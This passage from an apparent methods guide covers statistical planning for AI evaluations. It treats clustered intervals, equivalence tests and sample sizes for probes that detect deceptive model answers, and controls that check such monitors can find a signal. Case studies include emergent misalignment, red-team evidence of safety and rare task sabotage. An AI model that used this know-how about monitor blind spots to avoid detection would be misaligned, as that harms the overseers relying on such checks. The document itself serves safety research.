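Resampling by cluster avoids the algebra. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, but the researcher draws whole scenarios and keeps every answer to each one drawn. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that does this for evaluation scores. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of models that defend people against social engineering, resampled its 20 families of scenarios this way. Its stated caveat is that the intervals describe variation among families its researchers constructed and guarantee nothing about deployment.

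*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) did the same for a probe that looks for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent reads. The test set had 20 agent runs of many steps each, and the paper resampled whole runs. The resulting interval covers only variation between test runs, not variation from the choice of prompt templates, the train-test split, or retraining the probe.

### When 8,387 observations are worth about 870

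Even a small correlation within clusters can substantially reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a language model that judges many items in one conversation drifts towards its earlier verdicts. Twelve models judged 63 items, both alone and after conversations of various lengths in which the verdicts were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Each of the 8,387 resulting bias scores compared a model's ten repeated judgments of an item after a conversation to its judgments of that item alone. The correlation between scores for the same item was only 0.066, but each item had about 133 scores, so the design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7, and the 8,387 scores gave about as much information as 870 independent ones.

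Temkit used the correlation within items because it was larger than the correlation within models, which was 0.026. But each model had about 700 scores, so the design effect for models is about 19, and the observations are worth about 440 independent ones. Counting both kinds of cluster lowers the figure to about 300. The estimate of 870 is fair for a claim about these twelve models, but too high for a claim about language models in general.

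The formula is also an approximation. It implies that the interval for the overall effect is about three times as wide as an ordinary one, but when Temkit resampled whole items, the interval was a little less than twice as wide. The formula assumes that every pair of scores for an item is equally correlated, which is unlikely here because "yes" and "no" histories shift the scores in different directions. Researchers need the formula to plan a study, but once they have the data, an interval from resampling is usually better.

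Accounting for clustering changed one of Temkit's results. For the 21 items on content moderation, an ordinary t-test gave a p-value below 0.0000001 after correction for multiple tests. The clustered interval for the same effect ran from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero.

### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors and resampling both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the study, so having many answers doesn't compensate for having few scenarios. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are roughly normal, the simplest version of either method gives a 90% interval that is too narrow. The correct interval is about 8% wider with 20 clusters, 45% wider with five, and more than twice as wide with three. Using a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one provides most of this correction. The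 error is worse when clusters are unequal in size, because one or two of them may dominate the result.

*Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) mentions economic studies with 11 to 19 clusters and warns that methods designed for many clusters may be unreliable for so few. The wild bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviations, is more reliable with small numbers of clusters. But if the clusters are three specially trained models, there are only eight possible patterns of signs. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is then 1/8, so a negative claim about such models in general could never be statistically significant at the 5% level.

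*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual clustered intervals also fail in small evaluations, and highlights a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. Such a model needs a prior on how much clusters vary, and with only three clusters the result will depend heavily on that prior. Adding more scenarios or models is better where feasible.

### A "bounded absence" on 195 test items

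In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf tested whether a model has a separate disposition to be misaligned that can be removed without harming its ability to write a villain's lines on request. He removed a candidate direction from the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones (195 test items) and its preference for playing a bad character convincingly (120 items).

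If the disposition were separable, the first score should have fallen much further than the second. Instead, the first fell by 0.233 and the second by 0.460 in log probability. The 95% interval for the difference between the two drops was −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, which is inside the ±0.4 margin that Nadaf set before the run. Nadaf concludes in an appendix that the result supports "a bounded absence", meaning that any selective effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

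However, the 195 items come from only 75 prompts, each used two or three times with different answers. If items from the same prompt carried identical information, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide (√(195/75)). It would run from about −0.48 to 0.28, past the lower limit of −0.4. The claim would fail even if the interval were only 1.3 times as wide.

The 120 items in the second set have the same problem, because they are 24 distinct items in five framings each. If both sets have similar variances, perfect correlation within each prompt and each item would make the interval about 2.0 times as wide. A correlation of about 0.2 in both sets would be enough for the interval to reach the edge of the margin.

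Nadaf acknowledges the problem. The rest of the paper mostly uses the prompt as its unit, and when Nadaf recalculated this result by prompt, the interval extended beyond the margin. The main text therefore reports a failure to reject, with no equivalence bound, but a table in another appendix still describes an equivalence result. Nadaf also writes that the experiment establishes "an absence, not a bounded absence". Even that is too strong, because a non-significant result without a bound is inconclusive.

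The paper also gives the design's minimum detectable effect, 0.335 standard deviations, and treats a non-significant finding as ruling out effects above that size. This is the power approach that Schuirmann rejected for generic drugs. With the same precision, an estimate of 0.23 would have been non-significant, but its 95% interval would have reached 0.47.

The detectable effect would not have been a good reason for a margin either, because it grows as the data shrink, like the 15.2-point margin in the sycophancy study. If Nadaf had set the margin at the detectable effect of 0.335, the original interval would have just fitted inside it. Counting 75 prompts instead of 195 items could raise the detectable effect to 0.54, and the widened interval, from −0.48 to 0.28, would fit inside a margin of that size too. Nadaf could therefore make the same claim with less than half the sample.

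Nadaf's actual margin of 0.4 standard deviations did not change with the sample, but it is hard to defend as "small enough to be uninteresting". One standard deviation here is about 2.5 units of log probability, so the margin is about 1.0 unit. In a control experiment, removing a different direction gave a difference of −0.75, which the paper cites as evidence that its method can detect a large effect. That difference is within the margin, so it would count as negligible.

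## How many examples and training runs are needed

Once the margin is fixed, the number of examples follows from the standard error of AUROC and the rule for passing an equivalence test.

### Examples per class

With n deceptive and n honest answers, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is very nearly √(1/(6n)). TOST succeeds if the estimate lies at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. If the true AUROC is exactly 0.5, the estimate is equally likely to stray in either direction, so 80% power leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side. A normal variable exceeds 1.28 standard errors 10% of the time. The margin δ therefore has to be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, which gives

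n = 2.93² / (6δ²) = 1.43/δ²

If the researcher cares only about whether the signal is useful, they need just the upper limit and can allow the full 20% chance of failure there. This replaces 1.28 with 0.84 and reduces n to 1.03/δ².

| Margin | Examples per class below which TOST cannot pass | 80% power, both limits | 80% power, upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 143 | 103 |
| 0.05 | 180 | 571 | 412 |
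| 0.02 | 1,130 | 3,570 | 2,580 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. In studies with fewer examples than the second column lists, the 90% interval is wider than the range between the limits. These figures assume independent examples, so a researcher with clustered examples has to multiply the figures by the design effect.

*Ready to ROC* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) simulated 1,000 memory experiments with 200 items per class and an upper limit of 0.60. The equivalence test succeeded in 93% of them when the true AUROC was 0.50 and in 80% when it was 0.53, close to the formula's predictions of 93% and 78%. Few researchers seem to plan this way. An earlier study by two of the three found that only 65 of 239 eyewitness-memory experiments with this sort of analysis reported any power calculation, and only three of those calculations were fully reproducible.

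Equivalence tests need large samples mostly because their margins are small, and detecting a difference of the same size takes nearly as many examples. With 80% power, detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 takes about 523 examples per class, and showing that a useless probe is within 0.05 of chance takes 571. The same holds when two detectors score the same examples, as in a claim that a probe adds nothing to a monitor. In an example from Miller, finding a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes 969 questions, and showing that two equally good models differ by less than 3 points would take 1,058.

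### A signal that is weak but not useless

Few signals have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Suppose the true value is 0.52 and the margin is 0.05. The upper limit is then 0.03 away, and nearly all failed tests fail at that limit, so the requirement is 1.03/0.03², or about 1,145 examples per class. That is twice the 571 needed when the true AUROC is 0.5. The requirement rises to about 2,580 at a true AUROC of 0.53 and to above 10,000 at 0.54. If the researcher thinks a faint signal is likely, planning for 0.5 will produce an inconclusive study more often than not.

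The number of examples needed also depends on how the scores are distributed. In the worst case for classes of equal size, deceptive answers get only extreme scores and honest ones get middling scores, and a margin of 0.05 then requires 856 deceptive answers instead of 571.

### Unequal classes

Safety researchers usually have plenty of honest transcripts and few deceptive ones. If c is the share of deceptive examples, the total number required is

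N = (1.645 + z)² / (12c(1 − c)δ²)

where z is 1.28 for both limits and 0.84 for the upper one alone. *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* takes a formula of this form from Hollander and colleagues for a one-sided test of a difference, and the algebra is the same here.

The size of the rarer class, here the deceptive examples, limits the test's power. Adding honest examples reduces the number of deceptive ones required, but never below 0.71/δ², which is half the number required when the classes are equal in size. At a margin (δ) of 0.05, that minimum is 286, and with fewer deceptive examples, no number of honest ones will give 80% power. The researcher needs 357 deceptive examples with four honest ones for each, and 314 with ten.

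The study of false reports by AI agents had 37 deceptive transcripts and 295 honest ones, which together are about as informative as 66 of each. A useless probe tested on them would have an 80% chance of passing only if the margin were at least 0.148. Having a million honest transcripts would reduce that minimum margin only to 0.139. If 200 in every 100,000 transcripts from real use are deceptive, a laboratory would have to label about 143,000 to find 286 deceptive ones.

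When a researcher can choose the mix freely, classes of equal size are usually close to the best choice. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test*, prove that exceptions depend on how much each class's placements vary. An example's placement is the share of the other class that it outscores. The class with the more variable placements should get more examples. With extreme scores, the honest answers' placements don't vary, so nearly all the extra effort should go into collecting deceptive answers.

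### What retraining adds

Testing a fixed probe is enough for a claim about that probe, but the claim that "probes trained this way do not track deception" also covers probes that other training runs would have produced. Ordinary logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so changing the random seed doesn't change the probe, but changing the sample of training answers does. For small neural networks and SAEs, the seed also matters.

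Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, work out how many runs it takes to show that two training methods are equally good. They split the variance of a run's measured AUROC into two parts. One part, σ², comes from the training seed, because each run produces a model with a slightly different true AUROC. The other, v, comes from the finite set of test items. With n runs per method, each scored on its own test items, the difference between the two averages has

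SE² = 2(σ² + v)/n

and if the true difference is Δ, the chance of certifying equivalence is

power = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

or zero if this comes out negative. For Δ = 0 and 80% power, the number of runs per method is

n = 2(σ² + v)(1.645 + 1.28)² / δ²

The number of runs needed comes from the same calculation as the number of examples, with runs as the units. Because researchers have few runs and must estimate the variance from them, Knopov and Shvai use values from a t-distribution instead of a normal distribution, which slightly increases the number needed.

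They tested the formula on 270 combinations of seed variance, number of runs, average AUROC and true difference, simulating 2,000 studies for each. The predicted power was never off by more than 2.5 percentage points when there were five or more runs and the predicted power was at least 20%. The prediction was unreliable with two or three runs, so they advise using at least five even when the formula gives fewer.

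### Two runs where twelve were needed

The motivating case is Knopov's earlier comparison of two ways to train an image classifier that should also notice images unlike its training data. Two runs of one method gave AUROCs of 0.6998 and 0.7047, and two runs of the other gave 0.7003 and 0.7155. The averages differ by 0.0056, which is within the 0.01 margin, and many papers would have described the methods as comparable. But the equivalence test (TOST) gave p = 0.33, with a 90% interval for the difference from −0.032 to 0.043.

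Two runs per method were too few to certify equivalence reliably. In simulations matched to the variation among those four runs, they did so about 3% of the time even when the methods were identical. For 80% power with a margin of 0.01, each method would have needed 12 runs if the methods were identical, or about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056. With a margin of 0.005, identical methods would have needed 45 runs each. The figure of 12 is rough because two runs per method give a very poor estimate of the variance. Under the simplest model of the runs, its 95% range goes from 4 to about 430.

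More test images would have measured each run's AUROC more exactly, but the runs would still have differed from one another. Each run already had 10,000 familiar images and about 57,000 unfamiliar ones, and Knopov and Shvai estimate that item noise made up only 14% of the variance. Ignoring the differences between runs makes results look more precise than they are. In another simulation, the researchers built 95% intervals by resampling test items while treating the trained models as fixed. When the seed variance was large, those intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't improve this.

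### Runs and examples for a probe

Suppose, as an invented example, that retraining a deception probe on fresh answers changes its true AUROC by a standard deviation of 0.03. A researcher trains the probe once, tests it on 571 answers per class with a margin of 0.05, and calculates the standard error from the test answers alone. If probes trained this way have an average AUROC of 0.55, at the edge of the margin, the researcher will wrongly declare them negligible about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

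More runs on the same 571 answers per class can't bring the study to 80% power, because the variance from those answers alone already equals the maximum that 80% power allows. Doubling the answers to 1,142 per class halves that variance, which leaves room for variation between runs. Seven runs are then enough, or a few more to allow for having to estimate the variation between runs.

Comparing two training methods on a shared test set reduces the noise from the choice of items, because an item that is hard for every run lowers both averages and cancels out in the difference. Knopov and Shvai found that on one language task, adding the item variance to the observed variation between runs would have called for 20 runs per method when 5 were enough. A claim that a probe's AUROC is near 0.5 involves no second average, so the item noise does not cancel.

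The average over runs can also hide a rare good probe, which a safety team would care about. If one training run in twenty produces a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 and the rest perform at chance, the average is 0.52, well inside the margin. Five runs would miss the good probe 77% of the time. Knopov and Shvai warn about the opposite case, where runs occasionally fail outright, and recommend looking at the individual values before testing their average.

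### Planning from a pilot

Variance between seeds is hard to guess. Knopov and Shvai analysed one collection of language models trained with the same recipe, in which the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.002 on one task, 0.005 on another and 0.061 on a third. On the third task, a margin of one percentage point would require 636 runs per method.

Using a small pilot to choose the number of runs often gives too few, because a variance estimate from a few runs is more often too low than too high. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach on 1,000 networks that differed only in their seed. They drew five pilot runs per method, used the estimated variance in the sample-size formula, and then drew that number of new runs. Two-thirds of the pilots led to a study that was too small. They aimed for 80% power but achieved 66% at one margin and 60% at a tighter one. A minority of the seeds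 performed much worse than the rest, and ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time.

Using an upper 80% confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate raised the power to 80% and 78%. With five pilot runs per method, this means multiplying the estimated variance by 1.74. It requires about one and a half times as many runs in total, which is practical for a logistic regression but may not be for a fine-tuned language model. The pilot runs shouldn't be included in the final test, because the data being tested would then have influenced the sample size.

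### None of a hundred features

Claiming that none of K features tracks a property does not require adjusting the significance level for the number of features, as long as every feature has to pass its own test.

Requiring every feature to pass reduces power. If 100 independent features are all useless, each must pass with probability 0.8^(1/100), or 99.8%, to give an 80% chance that all of them pass. This raises the 1.28 in the formula to 3.06 and the required sample size to 3.69/δ².

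| Number of features | Examples per class, margin 0.10 | Examples per class, margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 571 |
| 10 | 258 | 1,032 |
| 100 | 369 | 1,475 |
| 10,000 | 577 | 2,309 |

The required numbers rise slowly with K, and correlated features need somewhat fewer examples because they tend to pass or fail together. But the table assumes that every feature has a true AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is implausible for a whole dictionary. If one of the 100 features has a true AUROC of 0.57, that feature alone needs about 1,145 examples per class to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.10. The sample size will therefore probably depend mostly on the feature whose true AUROC is furthest from 0.5, and much less on K.

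SAE features also raise a problem that more data can't solve. A feature that is active on fewer than 10% of deceptive answers and fewer than 10% of honest ones has an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 whatever it represents, because all the answers on which it is inactive tie at zero. Most features in a large dictionary are active less often than that. Nearly all of them would therefore count as negligible at a margin of 0.05, even if some are active only on deceptive answers. For sparse features, the margin should be set on the detection rate rather than AUROC.

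### The best layer

Choosing a layer by its score on the test data can lead to a false claim that a probe works. Suppose a researcher tests a useless probe at each of 32 layers, with 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers. If the layers were independent, the best AUROC would be about 0.69 on average, and at least one layer would differ significantly from 0.5 about 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figures are lower. A positive claim about the best layer would still need a correction for multiple comparisons or fresh data.

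This selection makes a negative claim harder to establish. If the intervals are equally wide and the highest one ends below 0.60, they all do, so the claim that no layer reaches 0.60 is sound. Reporting equivalence only for the layers that pass would still need a correction.

Another option is to choose the layer on validation data and test it once on new answers. This requires only the 571 examples per class needed for a single score at a margin of 0.05, but the claim then covers only the chosen layer. If the validation set was small, the choice may have been close to random.

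### Detection rates at strict thresholds

If a probe's detection rate is 10%, the chance that it catches none of n deceptive answers is 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 29, so a researcher whose probe catches nothing needs at least 29 deceptive answers to rule out that rate. Ruling out 6%, the rate that made the probe worth running in the reviewing budget, takes 49 answers, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

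These are minimums, and a single catch by chance would make the test fail. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even a useless signal catches 1% of deceptive answers, so it has only a 61% chance of catching none of the 49. A better plan for the 6% limit is to collect 78 deceptive answers and allow one catch, which gives 82% power. The number of answers needed rises steeply as the limit approaches the false-alarm rate. Ruling out a catch rate of 2% takes about a thousand deceptive answers, and ruling out 1.2%, the margin when deception is common, takes about 17,000.

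The threshold has to come from honest answers, and strict thresholds need many of them. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest of n honest scores, the probability that its true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) derives the minimum from this,

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

which for a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence is 299. With fewer, even the strictest threshold that the data can supply carries no such guarantee. With more, the researcher can use a lower score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the general formula, a sum of binomial probabilities. With 1,000 honest answers it allows the fifth-highest score.

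That guarantee protects a laboratory from too many false alarms. A negative claim needs the opposite one. Since too strict a threshold makes any probe look useless, the researcher has to be confident that the true false-alarm rate is *at least* 1%. By the same binomial reasoning, this means using the seventh-highest of 299 honest scores, or the 16th-highest of 1,000. The corresponding false-alarm rates average 2.3% and 1.6%. A probe that catches too few lies even at this looser threshold would also catch too few at exactly 1%. With 10,000 honest answers the average is below 1.2%, and the allowance costs very little. (Two guarantees at 95% can together fail up to 10% of the time, so a careful plan would set each at 97.5%.)

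### Harms too rare to exclude

The arithmetic of zero catches also applies to claims about a model's behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it to work out when a test with no harmful outputs is evidence of safety. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of such prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59%, and lowering that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

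Kaur then asks how far a clean result should shift belief between an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate that is half as large. Zero harms in n prompts multiply the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Halving the odds takes a perfect record on 138 prompts if the elevated rate, p, is 1%, and on about 139,000 if p is 1 in 100,000. With at most 100,000 prompts, even a perfect record can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

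The result holds only if the prompts are roughly independent and the scoring rule stays fixed, since a stricter judge counts more outputs as harmful and so raises p. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 prompts, and raising it tenfold would lower the boundary tenfold. Automated prompting could probably raise the limit a lot, although a million variations on a few templates would not be a million independent prompts. Kaur argues that current evidence doesn't rule out catastrophic harms below the boundary, but doesn't claim that any particular harm falls there. If none of 100,000 prompts produces a harmful output, that still excludes harm rates above about 3 in 100,000 on similar prompts, which may be enough for some purposes.

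A stronger attack can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur considers a skilled attacker whose campaign elicits harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 failed prompts, if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against the dangerous model and a 0.05% chance against the acceptable one. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, and evaluators have to estimate the 90% by trying the procedure on a model known to be dangerous.

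Positive examples are hard to collect when the behavior is rare. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, finding the 29 cases needed to rule out a 10% detection rate would take about 2.9 million transcripts. Instructing or training a model to sabotage its tasks is more practical, but a probe that fails on those examples may still work on sabotage that arises without such instruction or training.

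### Power calculated afterwards

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect were the one they observed. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" is a one-to-one function of the p-value, so it adds no information beyond the p-value. For the AUROC of 0.55 on 20 answers of each kind, the p-value was 0.59, which corresponds to an observed power of 8%. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 50%. In ordinary tests, a non-significant result therefore always has low observed power, and citing that low power as an explanation only restates that the result was non-significant.

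Observed power can also mislead. With 200 answers of each kind and the same AUROC, the p-value was 0.08 and the observed power was 41%. Someone who thinks a nonsignificant result is better evidence of no effect when observed power is higher would conclude that a p-value of 0.08 supports no effect more than one of 0.59 does. In fact, 0.08 is the stronger evidence against an AUROC of 0.5. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still lists observed power as a common error.

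*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) gives a medical example of two hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur with and without a treatment. Both results have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. The first ratio is 0.86 with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The second is 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which rules out any effect large enough to matter to a doctor.

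Substituting a meaningful effect for the observed one doesn't rescue the method, since that is the power approach that Schuirmann rejected for generic drugs.

Knopov and Shvai's figure of 3% also comes from a power calculation made afterwards, but they based it on the equivalence margin and the variation between runs, and set the true difference to zero. It shows that two runs per method were very unlikely to establish equivalence, even if the methods were identical. The evidence about the methods themselves is still the interval from −0.032 to 0.043.

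## Checking that the instrument could have found the signal

Suppose a bug in the researcher's code shuffles the activations, so that each answer gets another answer's score and the scores are just noise. With 571 deceptive and 571 honest answers and a margin of 0.05, the equivalence test will still succeed about 80% of the time, and with 5,000 of each it will succeed almost every time. More data makes the false conclusion more likely, because the interval around 0.5 will narrow whether or not the activations track deception.

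Drug regulators know this problem well. FDA guidance on control groups defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If half the patients forget their pills, a good drug and a bad one will look alike. A trial that finds a difference has shown that it could detect one. Finding that two drugs are similar doesn't show this, because they would look similar even if neither had worked. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a European draft, calls this a crucial difference from ordinary trials, where poor sensitivity doesn't raise the risk of a false claim. The draft says companies should plan in advance how they will check sensitivity. The most direct check is to include a third group on placebo. If the established drug beats placebo by its usual amount, the trial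 was able to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one.

A positive control, a case where the signal is known to be present, does the same job for a probe.

Negative controls, such as shuffled labels, can't show that a method would have found a signal. *Beyond the BLUE I* (2026), a paper on astronomical surveys, notes that a method that always returns the same value passes every test in which there is nothing to find. It therefore adds tests with a known non-zero answer, which the code has to recover without overshooting.

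In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show that a method can pass one kind of control and fail the other. They tested whether routing signals in image models, such as the weights that direct information between layers, help predict a model's errors better than its stated confidence alone. They generated labels from confidence alone, so that routing could add nothing, but a small neural-network probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests. The software had kept the training checkpoint with the best accuracy, while the comparison used log loss. Selecting checkpoints by log loss eliminated all the false gains.

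Then they implanted a weak signal in 20 simulated datasets in each of two settings. The signal was worth about 0.005 nats, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56 for a balanced label and normal scores. The corrected comparison found it in none of the datasets, although each had 5,000 test examples. A conditional permutation test found it in 11 of the 20 datasets in one setting and 10 of the 20 in the other. The corrected comparison raised no false alarms, but it apparently had no power to detect a signal this weak, so a null result from it would not have shown that routing adds nothing.

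### What a positive control has to match

The control should use the same model and layer as the claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ran the same control at two layers in each of two models. It removed the direction in a model's activations that should most affect the prediction of a concept's word, then checked whether a test detected the damage. In the smaller model, the detection rate was 100% at layer 8 and 79% at layer 4. In the larger model, it was 55% at layer 16 and 7% at layer 8. The control had failed at layer 8 of the larger model, because for 93% of features the removal damaged the concept less than it damaged everything else. The paper used the control only for the two layers of the smaller model, where it had the intended effect. If a test misses the control, researchers should therefore check that the control worked as intended before concluding that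 the test is insensitive.

The instrument also shouldn't be able to pass the control by a shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a method for detecting from activations whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Its only positive result came from data split by date, on which a "blind" classifier already scored 0.856. The method gave no verdict on that split, so it has not been shown to work on a real model, although its negative controls gave the expected negative results.

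The strength of the control matters most, and researchers most often get it wrong. An easy signal shows that the code runs, but a probe can read an easy signal and be blind to one the size of the margin. Imagine activations with p = 4,096 independent coordinates, equally noisy, in which deceptive answers are shifted by d standard deviations along one direction. The simplest linear probe estimates that direction by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one, using N training answers, half of each kind. The estimate picks up a little noise from every coordinate, so on new answers the probe separates the classes by only about

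d² / √(d² + 4p/N)

standard deviations. Take 400 training answers. If d is 3, the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and the trained one reaches about 0.82, which would pass most controls. If d is 0.36, the best possible AUROC is 0.60, and the trained probe reaches 0.506. An equivalence test on 571 new answers per class would then succeed about three times in four at a margin of 0.05. The result would be right about the trained probe, but anyone who concluded that no linear probe exceeds 0.55 would be wrong. Even 100,000 training answers would bring the trained probe only to about 0.57.

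The noise in real activations is uneven, so these figures are only a guide. A researcher can measure the true ones by injecting a signal into a set of only honest answers. This involves labeling a random half of them "positive" and shifting that half's activations by 0.36 standard deviations along some direction. The researcher then reruns the whole analysis, including the training and the choice of layer, with the planned number of examples, and repeats this for many directions. The share of runs that end in a claim of equivalence is the rate at which the study would miss a signal of that size.

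*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this for a negative result about the training of neural networks. It injected a known signal at several strengths and reran the whole pipeline each time. Detection became reliable only at about 7.7 times the level in the real data, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. It also notes that the check covers only linear signals, the kind it injected. Nadaf simulated each main statistic before running any model, once with no effect and once with a planted one. The six simulations took a few minutes of computing, and three of them led to a change in the design.

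Controls don't replace a power calculation, either. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a person-by-person analysis of physiological measurements that gave a null result, although its positive controls passed. A power calculation, done only afterwards, showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper points out that such a null result can be uninformative even when the controls pass.

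### A probe that could not read the prompt

Sion (2026) ran into most of these problems in turn and recorded each in *Before the Choice*. The paper asks whether, when a language model chooses one path over another, its activations just before the answer contain information about where the rejected path led.

Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model, short descriptions of branching maps. The model had to choose action A or B, each of which led to a separate branch of states ending in a reward. Sion had replaced the first candidate model because it scored 56% on a check of whether it could do the task, below the required 70%. This check tests the model rather than the probe, since a model that can't follow the map may have nothing to represent.

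Each pair of maps had the same best choice but differed in the rejected branch. The probe had to pick the second state on that branch out of six candidates, and a pair counted only if both picks were right. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion in advance and opened the sealed test data once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. Guessing would give about 0.028, and a baseline that used seven features of the text plus the model's choice scored 0.195. The probe had to beat four baselines but beat only one.

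That result could mean that the activations lacked the information, or that the probe couldn't decode it. Sion tested this by returning to the development data. Simple linear probes decoded the model's choice with 97–100% accuracy, so the recorded activations were sound. But the original probe couldn't reliably identify even states whose labels were printed in the prompt. It matched the activation against a fixed vector for each candidate label, computed out of context, and the labels were arbitrary names. When Sion represented each label by the model's activation as it processed that label, accuracy on one printed state rose from near chance to about 0.96.

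The better probe also scored well on the rejected branch, getting up to 69% of pairs right, but the task was flawed. The second level had only two states, one on each branch, and a decoder that identified the chosen state and picked the other got 81.8% of pairs right. No score on this task could therefore show that the activations held anything specific to the rejected path.

### A wrong chance level and a failed control

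Sion redesigned the maps so that the rejected branch forked into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. These outcomes were swapped between the two maps in each pair. In the main condition, the rules that differed between the two maps came after both labels in the prompt, so the label activations were bit-for-bit identical. A decoder that used only those activations and the choice had to give the same answer for both maps, so it would be right for exactly one of them.

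The first plan counted a pair as a success if the probe was right on both maps, and took chance to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This assumes that the two answers are independent. But a probe that has no information about the correct answers could still always give opposite answers on the two maps. Since the correct answers are also opposite, it would be right on both or wrong on both, and succeed on half the pairs. In a simulation of such a probe, the test falsely detected a signal 100% of the time. Before recording any activations for the new maps, Sion switched to accuracy on single maps, with chance at 0.50, and a test that treats each family of related maps as one unit. In new simulations, the false alarm rate was between 2.2% and 2.5%, against a target of 2.5%.

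The same mistake can hide a signal. If a probe gives the same answer for both maps in 60% of pairs, and is right on both maps in 60% of the remaining pairs, its success rate on pairs is 0.24. That looks like chance under the first plan, but its accuracy on single maps is 0.54.

In the first run on the new maps, accuracy on the rejected continuation was 0.479 (p = 0.75). As a control, Sion had also required the probe to identify the state that the chosen action led to, from 12 candidates, with an accuracy of at least 0.80. Its accuracy was only 0.399, so Sion classed the whole result as inconclusive. A looser plan might have counted the control as a success because 0.399 is nearly five times the guessing rate.

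There were two causes. The layer had been chosen by its score on the rejected continuation, where every layer scored near chance, so the choice was close to random. The probe also had too little training data. The control's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the number of training maps grew from about 218 to 421 to 852. Sion generated 3,000 more maps, chose the layer by its score on the control, and tested on families not used in either step. The control reached 0.886, and a second control, which tested for the continuation of the chosen branch, reached 0.756.

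### What an accuracy of 0.521 excludes

With the instrument working, accuracy on the rejected continuation was 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18, 141 families). Sion had set no margin, so it is more useful to report which accuracies the data exclude. The upper end of the 90% interval is about 0.55, so the data rule out a probe of this kind that is nearly as accurate on the rejected continuation as on the chosen one, but not one that is right 53 or 54% of the time.

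The controls support a narrower conclusion than the interval does, because they show only that the instrument can find signals of 0.756 and 0.886, which are much stronger than 0.55. This probe might still have missed a faint signal that a better-trained one would detect with an accuracy of 0.60. The second control was also easier than the main test in that it included maps where the label activations themselves could differ. The closest match to the main test is a comparison that Sion made afterwards, on 26 families in which the labels for the chosen branch were identical too. The probe's accuracy was 0.712, with an interval from 0.596 to 0.827.

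The result also depends on the order of the prompt. When the changed rules came before the labels, the probe read the rejected continuation with 0.703 accuracy. Sion concludes that the experiment detected no signal in the late condition but doesn't establish that such representations are absent.

The next step would have been a confirmatory test on about 600 new families. Sion declined to run it because, if the true advantage were the 0.02 seen so far, the test would have had a power of only about 0.35. The preregistered result would probably have been non-significant, and readers might have taken it for a general refutation.

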